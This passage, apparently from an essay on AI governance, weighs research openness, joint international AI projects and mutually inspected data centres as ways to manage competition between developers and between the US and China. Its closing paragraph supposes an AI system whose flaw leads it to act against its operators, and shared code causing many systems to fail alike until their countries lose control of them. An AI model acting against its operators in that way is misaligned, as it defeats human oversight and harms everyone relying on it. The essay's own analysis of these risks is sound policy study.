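Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) comes close to the opposite conclusion. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. In a close race, a leader couldn't spend six months finishing the safety work on a new system without losing first place. It also couldn't use a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate precautions.

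Gan's formula for catch-up time supports Bostrom. If copying becomes twice as fast in the 30-point example, the gap eventually shrinks to 15 points and the catch-up time to six months. If copying becomes instant, both fall to zero. Openness therefore takes away a leader's ability to pause alone. In Gan's model of three companies, this does no harm because openness also takes away their reason to race. But that holds only if every capable developer publishes everything.

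A single company that reads everyone else's research and hides its own could break this arrangement. Bostrom points out that when most knowledge is public, a small group could win by adding one final insight, whereas in a closed race it would have to make every discovery itself. Openness could therefore keep rivals level for years until an unnoticed group suddenly took the lead. Even a company that publishes its research has a short head start, because others need time to understand and apply a new idea.

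Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies would keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read what they published. The three companies in his scenario also have equal computing power. If the United States and China published all their research, the United States could still run far more AI researchers on the shared methods.

Current practice is closer to Bostrom's case. Chinese companies release many of their models, the leading American companies keep theirs closed, and both keep some research secret. This partial openness helps followers keep up without giving leaders a reason to slow down. Selective sharing would be safer. Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and goals, and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans. Outside supervision would make a sudden push easier to detect without giving every competitor the means to make one.

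### Joint projects and inspected data centres

The most modest joint project would cover only safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that companies could avoid a race to the bottom by coordinating their safety research. A company that left would keep what it had learned and nobody would lose much, so the project would have little effect on who was ahead. In Gan's model of the White House accord, companies also offset some of the benefit of better safety by moving faster.

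A more ambitious proposal is for governments to build advanced AI together, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of its particle accelerators. The wartime atomic project shows what can happen when one partner controls the facilities. British scientists worked on the bomb in the United States, but the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium were American. When Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946, Britain still had its scientists' knowledge but had to build its own plants, and it did not test a bomb until 1952.

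A partner cut off from a joint AI project might recover much faster if it had a copy of the model, since it would then need only enough chips to run the model and continue the research. How the partners divide the chips therefore matters more than how they divide the discoveries. If one country hosted four-fifths of the project's chips and seized them, it would have four times its former partner's computing power and, under the square-root rule, could do research twice as fast.

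Dividing the chips equally would remove this advantage, but the United States would have to send China enormous numbers of chips or move its own to a third country. This would reverse its export controls, and if the project collapsed, China could be a much stronger competitor than before because it would have half of the chips. The United States is therefore likely to want the chips at home, and China has more reason to refuse that arrangement than any other.

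Mutually inspected data centres avoid the problem of moving chips, since each country keeps its own. But a country can end the arrangement by expelling the inspectors, as North Korea did at its nuclear reactor in December 2002. It tested a bomb less than four years later. The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning, but North Korea kept the reactor and its fuel.

With AI, the time between the warning and a decisive lead could be much shorter. In Gan's case of two equal countries, a lead is decisive if it equals 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. A country that restarted after two years, when research capacity had quadrupled, would need only 3.9 months to gain that lead, so the other country would have to restart almost at once.

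Some designs would make a joint project harder to leave. The partners could divide the cryptographic keys to a model so that it ran only if both agreed, much as the International Space Station relies on both American and Russian equipment. The country hosting the machines might still use its physical access to extract the model, and it would keep any engineers who knew how to build another.

If the partners stay together, a joint project's effect on parity depends on which countries it excludes. A project limited to the United States and its allies could prevent any member from dominating the others and still give the group a decisive lead over China. Bostrom sees an advantage in a large lead, because it could let the coalition develop AI more slowly and safely. The excluded countries would have the same reasons for sabotage or war as if a single country were pulling ahead.

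A project that included both the United States and China would leave no outside rival close enough to race it. It might produce the most powerful AI, and whoever controlled the project could then override everyone else. Parity between the two countries would depend on the project's voting rules and on who could give the AI orders. The Soviet Union rejected a similar arrangement in 1946 partly because it expected other members to outvote it.

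Sharing also does little to protect people from the AI itself. If one system has a flaw that leads it to act against its operators, another country's independent system might help contain it. But Bostrom warns that developers who build on the same code may all copy the same flaw. A joint project might build only one system, and rivals that shared all their research might build several that fail in the same way. The countries could then remain level with one another and still all lose control of their AI.
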